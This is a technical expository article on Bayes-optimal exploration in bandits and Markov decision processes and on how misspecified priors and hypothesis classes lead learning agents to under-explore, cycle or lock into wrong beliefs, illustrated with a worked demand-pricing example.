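# Bayesian exploration when the model may be wrong: misspecified priors, hypothesis classes and update rules

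## Bayes-optimal exploration and the choices it takes as given

In Bayesian exploration, an agent (a computer program, say, or a firm trying out prices) starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might face and revises that distribution as results come in. It chooses each action based on both the immediate reward and what the agent will learn from it. The idea has roots in statistics and control theory and is now a branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward.

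Bayes-optimal exploration is attractive because it turns the question of how much to explore into a calculation with a definite answer, but that answer is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If the agent never considered the true environment, or gave it almost no probability, the calculation can lead it to explore far too little while being fully confident. Researchers have responded by learning the prior from experience, enlarging the set of environments or using several sets, changing how the agent updates, and giving up the single prior.

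### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent has $K$ arms and pulls one in each of $T$ rounds, where $T is called the horizon. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution unknown to the agent. In a Bernoulli bandit, arm $a$ gives a reward of 1 with probability $\theta_a$ and 0 otherwise. The agent observes a reward only from the arm it pulls, so pulling the arm that looks best (exploitation) uses up a pull that could have gone to learning about the others (exploration).

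Pulling an arm leaves the agent's situation as it was. In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions also move the agent around. An MDP consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the agent knows $P$ and $R$, the most it can expect to earn from state $s$ with $n$ decisions left satisfies the Bellman equation

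$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_0=0,$$

which one solves backwards from the last decision. There is no learning here. An agent that knows $P$ has no reason to explore.

### Beliefs as part of the state

Suppose now that the transition probabilities depend on an unknown parameter $\theta$. The hypothesis class is the set of values of $\theta$ that the agent considers. The prior $b_0(\theta)$ is its initial weight on each of them, the likelihood is the probability that each $\theta$ gives to the data, and the posterior is the weight after updating by Bayes' rule:

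$$b_t(\theta)=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,b_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\text{data}\mid\theta')\,b_0(\theta')}.$$

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2016), describes the simple update for a Bernoulli arm. The prior over the arm's probability of success is Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$. Each success adds one to $\alpha$, each failure adds one to $\beta$, and the expected reward of the next pull is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Starting from Beta$(1,1)$, two successes and a failure give Beta$(3,2)$ and an expected reward of 0.6.

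The current posterior is the agent's belief state, $b$. Two agents in the same physical state but with different histories should often act differently, so the physical state alone does not determine the best action. The pair $(s,b)$ does, a point that *Knowledge is reward* (2021) puts in terms of the Markov property: the optimal policy lacks it until one adds the belief to the state. Planning over such pairs is itself an MDP, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Its Bellman equation is

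$$V_n(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{n-1}(s',b')\Big],\qquad P(s'\mid s,a,b)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s'\mid s,a).$$

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, which the agent knows in this version. $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ is the agent's forecast of the next state, averaged over hypotheses with weights given by the belief $b$. $V_{n-1}(s',b')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$ with belief $b'$, which Bayes' rule produces from $b$ after the agent sees the move from $s$ to $s'$. For discrete states, the belief can be a table of counts. If action $a$ in state $s$ has a count of 3 for one successor and 1 for another, the forecast is 3/4 and 1/4, and another visit to the more frequent successor changes it to 4/5 and 1/5. A bandit has only one physical state, so the sum runs over the possible rewards and $R$ becomes the expected reward under $b$. Many papers use an infinite horizon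 and multiply the future term by a discount factor $\gamma<1$.

A policy that attains the maximum at every pair $(s,b)$ is Bayes-optimal. Such a policy is hard to find because the number of reachable pairs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Two agents with the same forecast

An agent has ten pulls on a two-armed bandit. It knows that the safe arm always pays 0.5. It has never tried the other arm and expects that arm's first pull to yield 0.4.

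Suppose the agent has ten pulls and a safe arm that pays 0.5 per pull. Its class holds two hypotheses about the untried arm, that it always pays 1 (probability 0.4) and that it always pays 0 (probability 0.6). One pull reveals which is true. Trying the arm first has an expected total of 6.7: 0.4 from the first pull, $0.4\times 9\times 1=3.6$ from staying with the arm if it pays, and $0.6\times 9\times 0.5=2.7$ from returning to the safe arm if it doesn't. Never leaving the safe arm yields 5. The agent therefore explores, and it would still do so with only two pulls left (1.1 against 1).

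Suppose instead that each pull of the untried arm is an independent coin toss with a known 0.4 chance of paying. The forecast for the next pull is unchanged, but the agent now learns nothing from the outcome. Each pull also loses 0.1 on average compared with the safe arm, so the agent never pulls the untried arm.

Both agents are Bayes-optimal. Someone who asked each of them only about the next pull could not tell them apart.

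### Why there is no exploration bonus

Many learning algorithms explore because their designers add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states that are new or hard to predict. The Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need one. The 3.6 in the calculation above is ordinary reward, which the agent can collect only if it first finds out that the arm pays. The Bellman equation counts this reward because the future value depends on the belief $b'$. Information is worth exactly as much as the better decisions it makes possible. Suppose the untried arm either always pays 0.1 or always pays 0.3. One pull would reveal which, but the agent still wouldn't try it, because both amounts are below 0.5. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty whose removal raises expected future return.

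A bonus can go wrong where this calculation does not. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent that earns a bonus for surprise keeps watching a source of pure noise. The coin with chance 0.4 is such a source. Its average surprise, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability of what happens, is 0.67 per pull and never falls, however well the agent knows the coin. If surprise has a weight above about 0.15 in the reward, the agent will pull the coin forever and lose 0.1 each time. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn more generally that a persistent bonus changes the task and may bias the trained policy away from the one that solves the original problem. Bonuses are still useful as substitutes when exact planning is infeasible. The review *Combining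 Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) covers several such bonuses, including one that uses the variance of the posterior.

The agent still loses some reward by exploring. An agent that knew from the start whether the untried arm gives a reward would earn 7 on average ($0.4\times 10+0.6\times 5$), while the Bayes-optimal agent earns 6.7. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing driver on a track of unknown slipperiness, who loses time on the first lap by braking a few times to find out how the car behaves.

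*Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) goes further, arguing that the dilemma between exploring and exploiting is a pathology of frequentist methods, which judge a policy against the unknown true environment instead of conditioning only on what the agent has observed. This seems right about the planning step but is less convincing about the whole problem, because someone still had to decide whether to model the untried arm as an all-or-nothing machine or a coin, and that decision determined how much the agent would explore.

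### The four choices

The equation takes four choices as given. The hypothesis class is the set of $\theta$ over which the forecast averages, the state description is $s$, the prior is the $b$ with which the recursion starts, and the update rule turns $b$ into $b'$. Murphy notes that with exact inference the prior uniquely determines the optimal algorithm. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez et al., 2012) calls the resulting actions best "with respect to" the agent's prior belief. The equation does not include uncertainty about the four choices (meta-uncertainty) unless the designer adds it.

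The example above varied the class. The prior can do the same work within a single class. Let the agent consider every coin, with a Beta prior whose mean is 0.4. Under Beta$(0.8, 1.2)$ one success lifts the expected reward to $1.8/3=0.6$. Trying the arm once and keeping it only if it pays is then worth $0.4+0.4\times 9\times 0.6+0.6\times 9\times 0.5=5.26$, so the agent explores. Under Beta$(40,60)$ even nine successes in a row would lift the expected reward only to $49/109$, about 0.45. No possible result could change the agent's mind in time, and it never explores. (The all-or-nothing machine and the coin of known chance are the two ends of this range: the limits as $\alpha+\beta$ goes to zero and to infinity with the mean held at 0.4.)

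The state description limits which patterns the agent can learn. Suppose the untried arm pays 1 on every even-numbered pull of the ten and 0 on every odd-numbered one. An agent whose state includes a clock can learn this pattern, and a player who knew it would earn 7.5 by alternating between the arms. An agent without a clock can at best model the arm as a coin with chance 0.5, no better than the safe arm, and more data will not reveal the pattern to it. The update rule matters too, because the value of a pull depends on how far the agent expects the result to shift its belief. If the agent gave each observation half its usual weight, the same success would shift its belief less and exploration would be worth less.

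### The Gittins index and Thompson sampling

For one important family of bandits the exact solution is far cheaper than the BAMDP suggests. With an infinite horizon and discount factor $\gamma$, John Gittins showed in 1979 that one can give each arm $i$ a number of its own,

$$G_i=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_i(t)\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]},$$

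and that always pulling the arm with the largest number is Bayes-optimal. Here $r_i(t)$ is the reward from the arm's pull at step $t$, and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling it; the index is the best rate of discounted reward that any stopping rule can extract. With $\gamma=0.9$ the all-or-nothing arm has an index of 0.87 (pull once, go on only if it pays) and the coin has an index of 0.4. The safe arm's is 0.5, so the theorem reproduces both decisions. The condition is that the arms be independent: a pull of one must neither change the others nor carry any information about them. If the same unknown fact governs two arms, the theorem no longer applies.

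Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is much simpler than Bayes-optimal exploration but not exactly optimal. At each step the agent samples one hypothesis from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, observes the result and updates the posterior. It therefore picks each action with the probability it currently assigns to that action being best. In an MDP, the usual version samples one hypothesis at the start of each episode, solves the MDP that hypothesis describes, and follows the resulting policy until the episode ends.

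The method explores because the posterior is spread out, and it never calculates the value of the information it might gain. In the all-or-nothing example, the agent draws "always pays" with probability 0.4 at each pull until it has tried the arm. It may put off the test for several pulls, or make it on the last one, when there are no later pulls in which to use the result. Its expected total over the ten pulls is about 6.40, compared with 6.7 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

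### Regret

To compare methods one needs a benchmark, and the usual one is regret: the reward lost against always taking the best action. For a bandit with parameter $\theta$,

$$\text{Regret}_T(\theta)=T\max_a\mu_a(\theta)-\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big],$$

where $\mu_a(\theta)$ is the mean reward of arm $a$. Bayesian regret averages this over a prior on $\theta$. Worst-case regret takes the largest value over a class of environments. In the all-or-nothing problem, never trying the second arm has a regret of 5 if the arm pays and 0 if it does not, so the Bayesian regret is 2 and the worst-case regret is 5. Trying it first has a regret of 0 if it pays and 0.5 if it does not, which makes 0.3 and 0.5. Since the benchmark does not depend on the policy, a Bayes-optimal policy also has the lowest Bayesian regret for its own prior. It carries no such promise for the worst case.

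Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of about 0.60 here, nearly twice the minimum, which is close to the upper limit for two arms. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, Guha and Munagala proved that with two arms it pulls the worse arm at most twice as often as the optimal policy does, in expectation under the prior and for any horizon. For Bernoulli arms with a Beta prior, Agrawal and Goyal bounded the regret of Thompson sampling by order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for every value of $\theta$, and no algorithm can improve on this worst-case rate except by removing the logarithm.

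A worst-case guarantee does not depend on a prior, but it still depends on a hypothesis class, because the worst case is the maximum over a specified set of environments. For example, Agrawal and Goyal's bound covers every Bernoulli bandit, but it does not cover an arm whose probability of reward depends on the time.

### Wrong prior, wrong class

A problem is realizable if the true environment lies in the agent's hypothesis class. The prior may still be misspecified in a realizable problem, meaning that it differs from the distribution that environments are actually drawn from. If the class does not contain the true environment, the class itself is misspecified. The problem changes greatly when the prior probability of the true environment reaches zero, which is where the first case becomes the second.

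Liu and Li studied how a poor prior affects Thompson sampling with two arms and two models, one of them true. When the prior probability $p$ of the true model is small, regret over $T$ pulls is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$, and they found a lower bound of the same order. Cutting $p$ from one in ten to one in a thousand makes the bound ten times larger. Regret per pull still goes to zero for any fixed $p>0$, but at $p=0$ the bound is infinite. Gopalan and colleagues (also covered by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues) explicitly assume that the prior gives the true model positive probability, the "grain of truth" condition. For a finite set of models, they show that with high probability the number of pulls of inferior arms stays below a prior-dependent constant plus a term that grows only like $\log T$.

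These theorems concern Thompson sampling, and a Bayes-optimal planner can do worse under a poor prior. Suppose the agent with the Beta$(40,60)$ prior and ten pulls faces an untried coin whose true chance of reward is 0.6, a value its hypothesis class includes. The agent never tries the coin, so it never gets the data that would correct its prior. If it faced the same ten-pull problem afresh every day, it would lose an average of one unit of reward a day indefinitely. Thompson sampling with that prior would draw a chance above 0.5 about 2 per cent of the time, and if it kept its posterior from day to day, it would eventually learn that the coin is better. The planner would also try the coin if the horizon were long enough, because the possible gain from exploring grows with $T$ and the reward risked in a fair trial does not.

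If the class is wrong, more data may not help. Suppose the agent with the all-or-nothing class, which assumes an arm either always succeeds or never does, faces the same coin, with a 0.6 chance of success. With probability 0.4 the first pull fails, and the agent concludes that the arm never succeeds and abandons it. Otherwise it stays with the arm until the first failure. The data then rule out both hypotheses, and the update is undefined because Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero.

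How far a hypothesis lies from the truth needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If data come from $p$ and the agent predicts with $q$,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

is the average log-likelihood that it loses per observation. It is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the unavoidable noise of a coin does not count against a correct model of it. For a coin that pays with chance 0.6 and a hypothesis of 0.4, the divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.4)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.6)\approx 0.081$. For a hypothesis of 0.9 it is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)\approx 0.311$. For "always pays" it is infinite, since a single failure refutes the hypothesis outright.

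The same quantity determines how much exploration is needed when the class is right. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any algorithm that does well on every bandit of a given kind must, in the long run, pull an inferior arm about $\ln T$ times divided by the divergence between that arm's rewards and the best arm's. For two arms that pay off with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and a horizon of 10,000, that is roughly 114 pulls of the inferior arm.

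When the class is wrong, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true model, the member of the class with the smallest divergence from the data. Suppose the agent considers only the chances 0.4 and 0.9 for a coin whose real chance is 0.6. After 100 tosses, the log-likelihoods differ on average by $100\times(0.311-0.081)\approx 23$ in favour of 0.4, or odds of about ten billion to one. The pseudo-true model, 0.4, puts the coin below the safe arm's 0.5, whereas 0.9 would have led the agent to the better arm despite predicting the tosses much less accurately.

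## What happens when every model in the class is wrong

### Data that the agent does not influence

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule shows why the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true model. After $n$ observations $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the log of the posterior odds between two hypotheses $q_1$ and $q_2$ is

$$\ln\frac{b_n(q_1)}{b_n(q_2)}=\ln\frac{b_0(q_1)}{b_0(q_2)}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{q_1(y_t)}{q_2(y_t)}.$$

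If the observations are independent draws from a distribution $p$, the average term in the sum tends to $D(p\,\|\,q_2)-D(p\,\|\,q_1)$. The odds in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence therefore grow exponentially, even if both hypotheses are false, and the prior contributes only a constant factor.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result that in the limit the posterior puts all its weight on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the class, on where the prior puts weight and on the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior also concentrates near the pseudo-true models in classes that no finite list of parameters can describe.

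When the class is right, the set contains only the true value and the posterior converges to it. If the class is wrong, the set may contain several hypotheses, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any distribution over them. Suppose, for example, that a coin's real chance of heads is 0.5 and the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each head adds 0.405 to the log-odds of 0.6 and each tail subtracts 0.405, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 tosses their standard deviation is about 40, and the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of being more than 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis. Given enough further tosses, it will become just as sure of the other, and it will keep switching between them forever.

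Ties of this kind are common when the class contains a continuum of parameters, because very different parameters can imply the same data. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that Bayes' rule then does choose among the tied parameters. In Jin's example, a worker explains a stalled career by ability $q$ and circumstances $c$, both between 0 and 1. The model predicts two average outcomes, $q(c-d)$ and $q(q-c)$, where $d$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The true averages are both zero, and two explanations fit them perfectly: either ability is zero and circumstances don't matter, or $q$ and $c$ both equal $d$.

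The two explanations differ in how many nearby parameters fit almost as well. The divergence is $\tfrac12 q^2[(c-d)^2+(q-c)^2]$. The area of parameters with divergence below a small $\epsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt\epsilon$ near $q=0$, but like $\epsilon$ near the point $(d,d)$. As data accumulate, the relevant $\epsilon$ shrinks and nearly all the weight goes to zero ability, so the worker becomes certain of that explanation even though the other fits the data exactly as well. The exponents, 1/2 and 1, are the "local learning coefficients" of the two explanations. Jin proves that the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest coefficient, whether or not the class contains the truth.

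### When the agent chooses its own data

A bandit agent sees only the results of the arms it pulls. If every hypothesis is wrong, different hypotheses may fit best on different arms, so the pseudo-true model depends on which arms the agent pulls.

The standard example is a firm that learns about demand while it sets prices. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, use a version in which the firm sells $z=\omega^*-\beta p+\varepsilon$ units at price $p$, where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance 1, and earns $pz$. The firm is certain of the wrong slope and considers only two intercepts. Suppose the true intercept $\omega^*$ is 12.5 and the true slope $\beta$ is 1.5, but the firm believes that the slope is 1 and that the intercept is either 12 (the high model) or 8 (the low model). With a slope of 1, the best price is half the intercept,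 which is 6 under the high model and 4 under the low one.

At a price of 6, the high model predicts sales of 6 and the low model predicts 2. True average sales are $12.5-9=3.5$. For normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference in means, which is 3.125 for the high model and 1.125 for the low one, so the low model is pseudo-true. At a price of 4, the predictions are 8 and 4 and the truth is 6.5, so the high model is pseudo-true by the same margin. The firm charges 6 when it acts on the high model and 4 when it acts on the low one, so the resulting sales support the model it did not act on.

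Esponda and Pouzo introduced the usual equilibrium concept for such situations, Berk–Nash equilibrium, in 2016. It consists of a policy $\alpha$, which gives each action a probability, and a belief $b$ over models that support each other. Whitmeyer (2026), in *How to Pick a Model if You Must*, states it for a single agent with finitely many actions and models. In the notation used here, the two conditions are

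$$\alpha(a)>0\;\Rightarrow\; a\in\arg\max_{a'}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\mu_{a'}(\theta),\qquad b(\theta)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\sum_a\alpha(a)\,D(P_a\,\|\,Q_{\theta' a}).$$

Let $P_a$ be the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$, $Q_{\theta a}$ the distribution that model $\theta$ predicts, and $\mu_a(\theta)$ the mean reward of $a$ under $\theta$. The agent takes only actions that are best given its belief, and its belief puts weight only on the models that best fit the outcomes of those actions.

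Neither price on its own is an equilibrium for the firm, but charging each price half the time can be. The two models then fit the pooled data equally well, and if the firm gives them equal probability, it expects a profit of 24 at either price and has no reason to prefer one. Whitmeyer notes that every finite problem has an equilibrium if mixtures are allowed. He also derives the equilibrium concept from eight axioms. One requires the agent to believe the correct model when exactly one of two models is correct, and another requires that information which all the models predict equally well neither help nor hurt any of them. The derivation is an argument for judging wrong models by KL divergence, but it does not imply that an agent who updates by Bayes' rule will ever reach the equilibrium.

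Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, had already shown that a monopolist with a misspecified model of demand can cycle between actions forever. As Jin explains it, the distributions that best fit the data from each action make another action optimal. The firm above also cycles if it always charges the price with the higher expected profit. It charges 6 until sales are disappointing enough that it switches to 4, then charges 4 until sales are strong enough that it switches back. Jin also reports that Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) later showed that if an agent does settle on an action, that action is a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, a stricter kind of Berk–Nash equilibrium that may not exist in a given problem.

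The cycling depends on the class being coarse as well as wrong. Suppose the firm considers every intercept, still believes that the slope is 1, and may charge any price. At price $p$ the best-fitting intercept is $12.5-0.5p$, and the best price under that belief is half the intercept. Only at $p=5$, where the fitted intercept is 10, would the firm choose the same price again. From a price of 6 it would fit an intercept of 9.5 and cut the price to 4.75, which is much closer to 5. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in models with continuous states and actions where a single number summarises the agent's belief. This firm settles at 5 and earns 25 per period, whereas the truly best price, about 4.17, would earn 26.04.

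### Patience can prevent convergence

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack showed in 2017 that a patient agent's beliefs may fail to converge in a problem where a myopic agent's beliefs converge. A small bandit problem illustrates how this can happen. An agent believes that one of arms A and B has a mean reward of 1 and the other has a mean reward of 0, with normal noise of variance 1. The agent also knows that a third arm always gives a reward of 0.6. In reality, A and B both have a mean reward of 0.4.

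The myopic agent pulls A if it is more than 60 per cent sure that A is the good arm, pulls B if it is less than 40 per cent sure, and takes the safe arm in between. An average of 0.4 is slightly closer to 0 than to 1, so pulling A or B makes the agent less confident in the arm it pulled. Eventually its belief lands between 40 and 60 per cent. It then takes the safe arm, learns nothing more, and earns 0.6 per pull from then on.

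A sufficiently patient agent doesn't stop there. It calculates that some more pulls of A or B would show which of them pays 1, and that the gain would last a very long time. That would be correct if either hypothesis were true, but neither is, so the agent keeps pulling A and B, its belief keeps swinging between the two hypotheses, and it earns 0.4 per pull forever. The agent calculates the Bayes-optimal value of information using only the hypotheses in its class, and here that calculation leads it to earn less than a less patient agent would.

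### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

With two arms, Thompson sampling keeps trying both as long as the posterior leaves some uncertainty about which is better. Dai and colleagues worked out its long-run behavior in this setting with two models, both of which may be wrong.

Call the models H and L, as with the firm, and let $b_t$ be the posterior probability of H. The analysis uses the log-odds $S_t=\ln\frac{b_t}{1-b_t}$, because Bayes' rule changes them by simple addition: $S_{t+1}=S_t+Z_{t+1}$, where $Z_{t+1}$ is the log of the ratio between the probabilities that H and L gave to the latest reward. The average step when the agent pulls arm $i$ is the drift at that arm,

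$$\Delta_i=D(P_i\,\|\,Q_{Li})-D(P_i\,\|\,Q_{Hi})=(h_i-l_i)\Big(g_i-\frac{h_i+l_i}{2}\Big).$$

The second form holds when rewards are normal with variance 1. Here $g_i$ is the true mean, and $h_i$ and $l_i$ are the means under H and L. A positive drift moves belief towards H.

If both models have the same best arm, Thompson sampling always pulls it. The data then come from a fixed distribution, as in Berk's theorem, and the posterior goes to H if the drift at that arm is positive and to L if it is negative. If the drift is zero, the posterior wanders, as it does for the agent with the tied coin. The agent pulls the same arm whatever it believes, so its average regret is zero if that arm is actually better and the full gap between the arms if it is not.

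Now let the models disagree, and write $\Delta_H$ for the drift at the arm that is best under H and $\Delta_L$ for the drift at the arm that is best under L. The agent pulls H's arm with probability $b_t$, so the expected step is

$$b_t\,\Delta_H+(1-b_t)\,\Delta_L.$$

Everything depends on the two signs.

**Uniform dominance** occurs when both drifts have the same sign. One model fits better whichever arm the agent pulls, and the posterior converges to that model with probability one. This always happens when one model is correct and the data distinguish it from the other. If H is true, for example, each drift equals the divergence of L from the truth, which is never negative. The other two regimes can therefore arise only when both models are wrong. If only the prior is wrong, the error changes only the starting point $S_0$.

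**The self-confirming regime** has $\Delta_H>0>\Delta_L$. Pulling H's arm produces evidence for H, which makes the agent pull that arm more often, and the same holds for L. The posterior ends up certain of one model, and chance decides which. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria. The expected step is zero at the belief

$$b^*=\frac{\Delta_L}{\Delta_L-\Delta_H},$$

and belief tends to rise above this threshold and fall below it. A lucky or unlucky run of early rewards can carry it across, so starting above the threshold does not guarantee that H wins. The probability that it does, from log-odds $s$, is the function $u(s)$ that solves $u(s)=\mathbb E[u(s+Z)]$ and rises from 0 for very low $s$ to 1 for very high $s$. Average regret is zero if the agent locks into the better arm and the full gap if it locks into the worse one.

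**The self-defeating regime** has $\Delta_H<0<\Delta_L$, so each model loses support when the agent acts on it. The posterior never converges, but its distribution converges to a unique stationary distribution spread over the whole range between 0 and 1. The agent therefore keeps pulling both arms in fixed long-run proportions, and average regret is the gap times the share of pulls that go to the worse arm. Because the steps must average zero in the long run, the share of pulls that go to H's arm is $\Delta_L/(\Delta_L-\Delta_H)$, the same expression that gives the threshold in the self-confirming regime.

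Under a poor prior with a grain of truth, regret per pull still goes to zero. In the self-defeating regime it never does, and in the self-confirming regime there is a positive probability that it doesn't. The signs depend only on the truth and the two models, and the result holds without normal rewards under mild conditions on the likelihood ratios. Dai and colleagues add that the two feedback loops also appear under other rules that choose actions from the posterior and keep giving each action some probability. The choice of rule changes how strongly belief affects action, and therefore changes the lock-in probabilities and the long-run shares.

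### The pricing model in numbers

For the firm, the two models always differ by the same amount, $\omega_H-\omega_L$, so the drift at price $p$ is

$$\Delta_p=(\omega_H-\omega_L)\big(\omega^*-\bar\omega+(\hat\beta-\beta)p\big),$$

where $\bar\omega$ is the average of the two intercepts and $\hat\beta$ is the believed slope. With a true intercept of 12.5 this is $4(2.5-0.5p)$, or $-2$ at a price of 6 and $+2$ at a price of 4. The firm is in the self-defeating regime.

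In the long run, the firm charges each price half the time. The price of 6 brings in $6\times 3.5=21$ and the price of 4 brings in $4\times 6.5=26$, so the firm averages 23.5 per period, 2.5 less than if it always charged 4. More data does not reduce this loss. The half-and-half frequencies match the mixed Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the firm's belief does not stay at the equilibrium's even odds. One period's sales change the log-odds with a standard deviation of 4, and a change of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55. The firm is often nearly certain of one model and, a few periods later, nearly certain of the other.

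Suppose now that the firm overestimates how sensitive its customers are, believing that the slope is 1.5 when it is 1. The true intercept is 8.33 (25/3). The best price under intercept $\omega$ is $\omega/3$, which gives 4 under the high model and 2.67 under the low one. The drift is $4(-1.67+0.5p)$, or $+1.33$ at the high price and $-1.33$ at the low price, so the best price under each model produces data that favor that model. The firm earns $4\times 4.33=17.33$ per period at the high price and $2.67\times 5.67=15.11$ at the low price. If it starts with even odds, by symmetry it has a probability of one half of settling permanently on the low price, which costs it 2.22 per period.

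The direction of the slope error decides which of the two kinds of trouble is possible, since

$$\Delta_{p_H}-\Delta_{p_L}=\frac{(\omega_H-\omega_L)^2(\hat\beta-\beta)}{2\hat\beta}.$$

A firm that underestimates price sensitivity can oscillate but cannot lock itself in by self-confirmation, and the reverse is true for a firm that overestimates it. For the oscillating firm, sales at the high price are 3.5, below the midpoint of 4 between the two predictions, and sales at the low price are 6.5, above the midpoint of 6.

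Either firm can also fall under uniform dominance. Dai and colleagues give the two-arm regret in that regime as zero, which is correct only if the winning model's arm is really the better one. Their more general formula for larger classes allows for cases where it isn't. For example, if the firm with believed slope 1 and true slope 1.5 has a true intercept of 13.2 instead, the drifts are $+0.8$ at a price of 6 and $+4.8$ at a price of 4. Both are positive, so the high model wins and the firm settles on a price of 6. It earns $6\times 4.2=25.2$, although a price of 4 would earn $4\times 7.2=28.8$. The table compares this case with the others, measuring losses against the better of the firm's two prices.

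| Believed / true slope | True intercept | Drift at high / low price | Profit at high / low price | Long-run behaviour | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1.5 | 11.5 | −6 / −2 | 15 / 22 | settles on the low price | 0 |
| 1 / 1.5 | 12.5 | −2 / +2 | 21 / 26 | alternates forever | 2.5 |
| 1 / 1.5 | 13.2 | +0.8 / +4.8 | 25.2 / 28.8 | settles on the high price | 3.6 |
| 1.5 / 1 | 8.33 | +1.33 / −1.33 | 17.33 / 15.11 | locks into either price | 0 or 2.22 |

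The top three firms make the same error about the slope, but it costs the first one nothing. As the true intercept rises from 12 to 13, the share of periods in which the firm charges 6 rises steadily from none to all. But 6 is the better price only if the true intercept is above 15. When the intercept is between 13 and 15, the firm becomes certain of the better-fitting model and therefore charges the worse price.

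### Larger classes

With $M$ models, the log-odds against a reference model form a list of $M-1$ numbers. Each model has a drift vector, the expected change in that list when the agent takes the action that is best under that model. The expected step is again the posterior-weighted average of these vectors.

In Dai and colleagues' analysis, if no weighting makes the average zero, the posterior approaches the edge of the set of possible beliefs, where at least one model has no weight. If a weighting that includes every model makes the average zero, that balance may be stable or unstable. A sufficient condition for each case uses the matrix $G$, whose columns are the differences between each model's drift vector and that of the reference model. When the noise is small enough relative to the drift, the posterior fluctuates among all $M$ models forever if the symmetric part of $G$ is negative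 definite, and the agent eventually drops some of them if it is positive definite. Negative definite here means roughly that movements away from the balance produce a pull back towards it. With two models, $G$ is the number $\Delta_H-\Delta_L$, which is negative in the self-defeating regime and positive in the self-confirming one.

Once some models have lost their weight, the remaining ones behave like a smaller problem of the same kind, and the same tests apply again. For example, an agent might discard eight of ten models and then alternate between the last two forever. The conditions leave some cases undecided and do not rule out more complicated cycles.

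A calculation suggests that beliefs over a large class of wrong models will rarely fluctuate forever among all of them, and will more often end in certainty about one model or alternation among a few. If the entries of the drift vectors are independent draws from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero, a balance exists among $M$ models with probability $2^{1-M}$, which is one half for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. This is only a rough guide, because the drifts of real models are unlikely to be independent. Real models usually share assumptions, as the firm's two models share a slope.

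### Whether the agent can notice

The agent cannot detect any of these cases from the posterior. Posterior odds compare models only with each other. If every model gave the data a probability a million times smaller, Bayes' rule would divide out the common factor and return the same posterior. A model can therefore have a posterior probability near one even if it predicts the data badly, as long as the other models do much worse.

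An absolute check compares a model's predictions with what happens. Suppose the firm that overestimates price sensitivity has locked into the price of 2.67. The low model predicts average sales of $8-1.5\times 2.67=4$, but actual sales average 5.67. After nine periods the average has a standard error of 1/3, so the prediction is off by about five standard errors. Over the same nine periods the log-odds in favour of the low model grow by 12 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 160,000. The firm therefore becomes very sure of the low model even though its own sales data contradict it.

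The oscillating firm has even better data for finding its mistake. It sells 3.5 on average at a price of 6 and 6.5 at a price of 4. The line through these two points is the true demand curve, with a slope of $-1.5$ and an intercept of 12.5. The firm loses 2.5 per period by running what amounts to a pricing experiment, but it never uses the result because no model in its class has a slope of $-1.5$.

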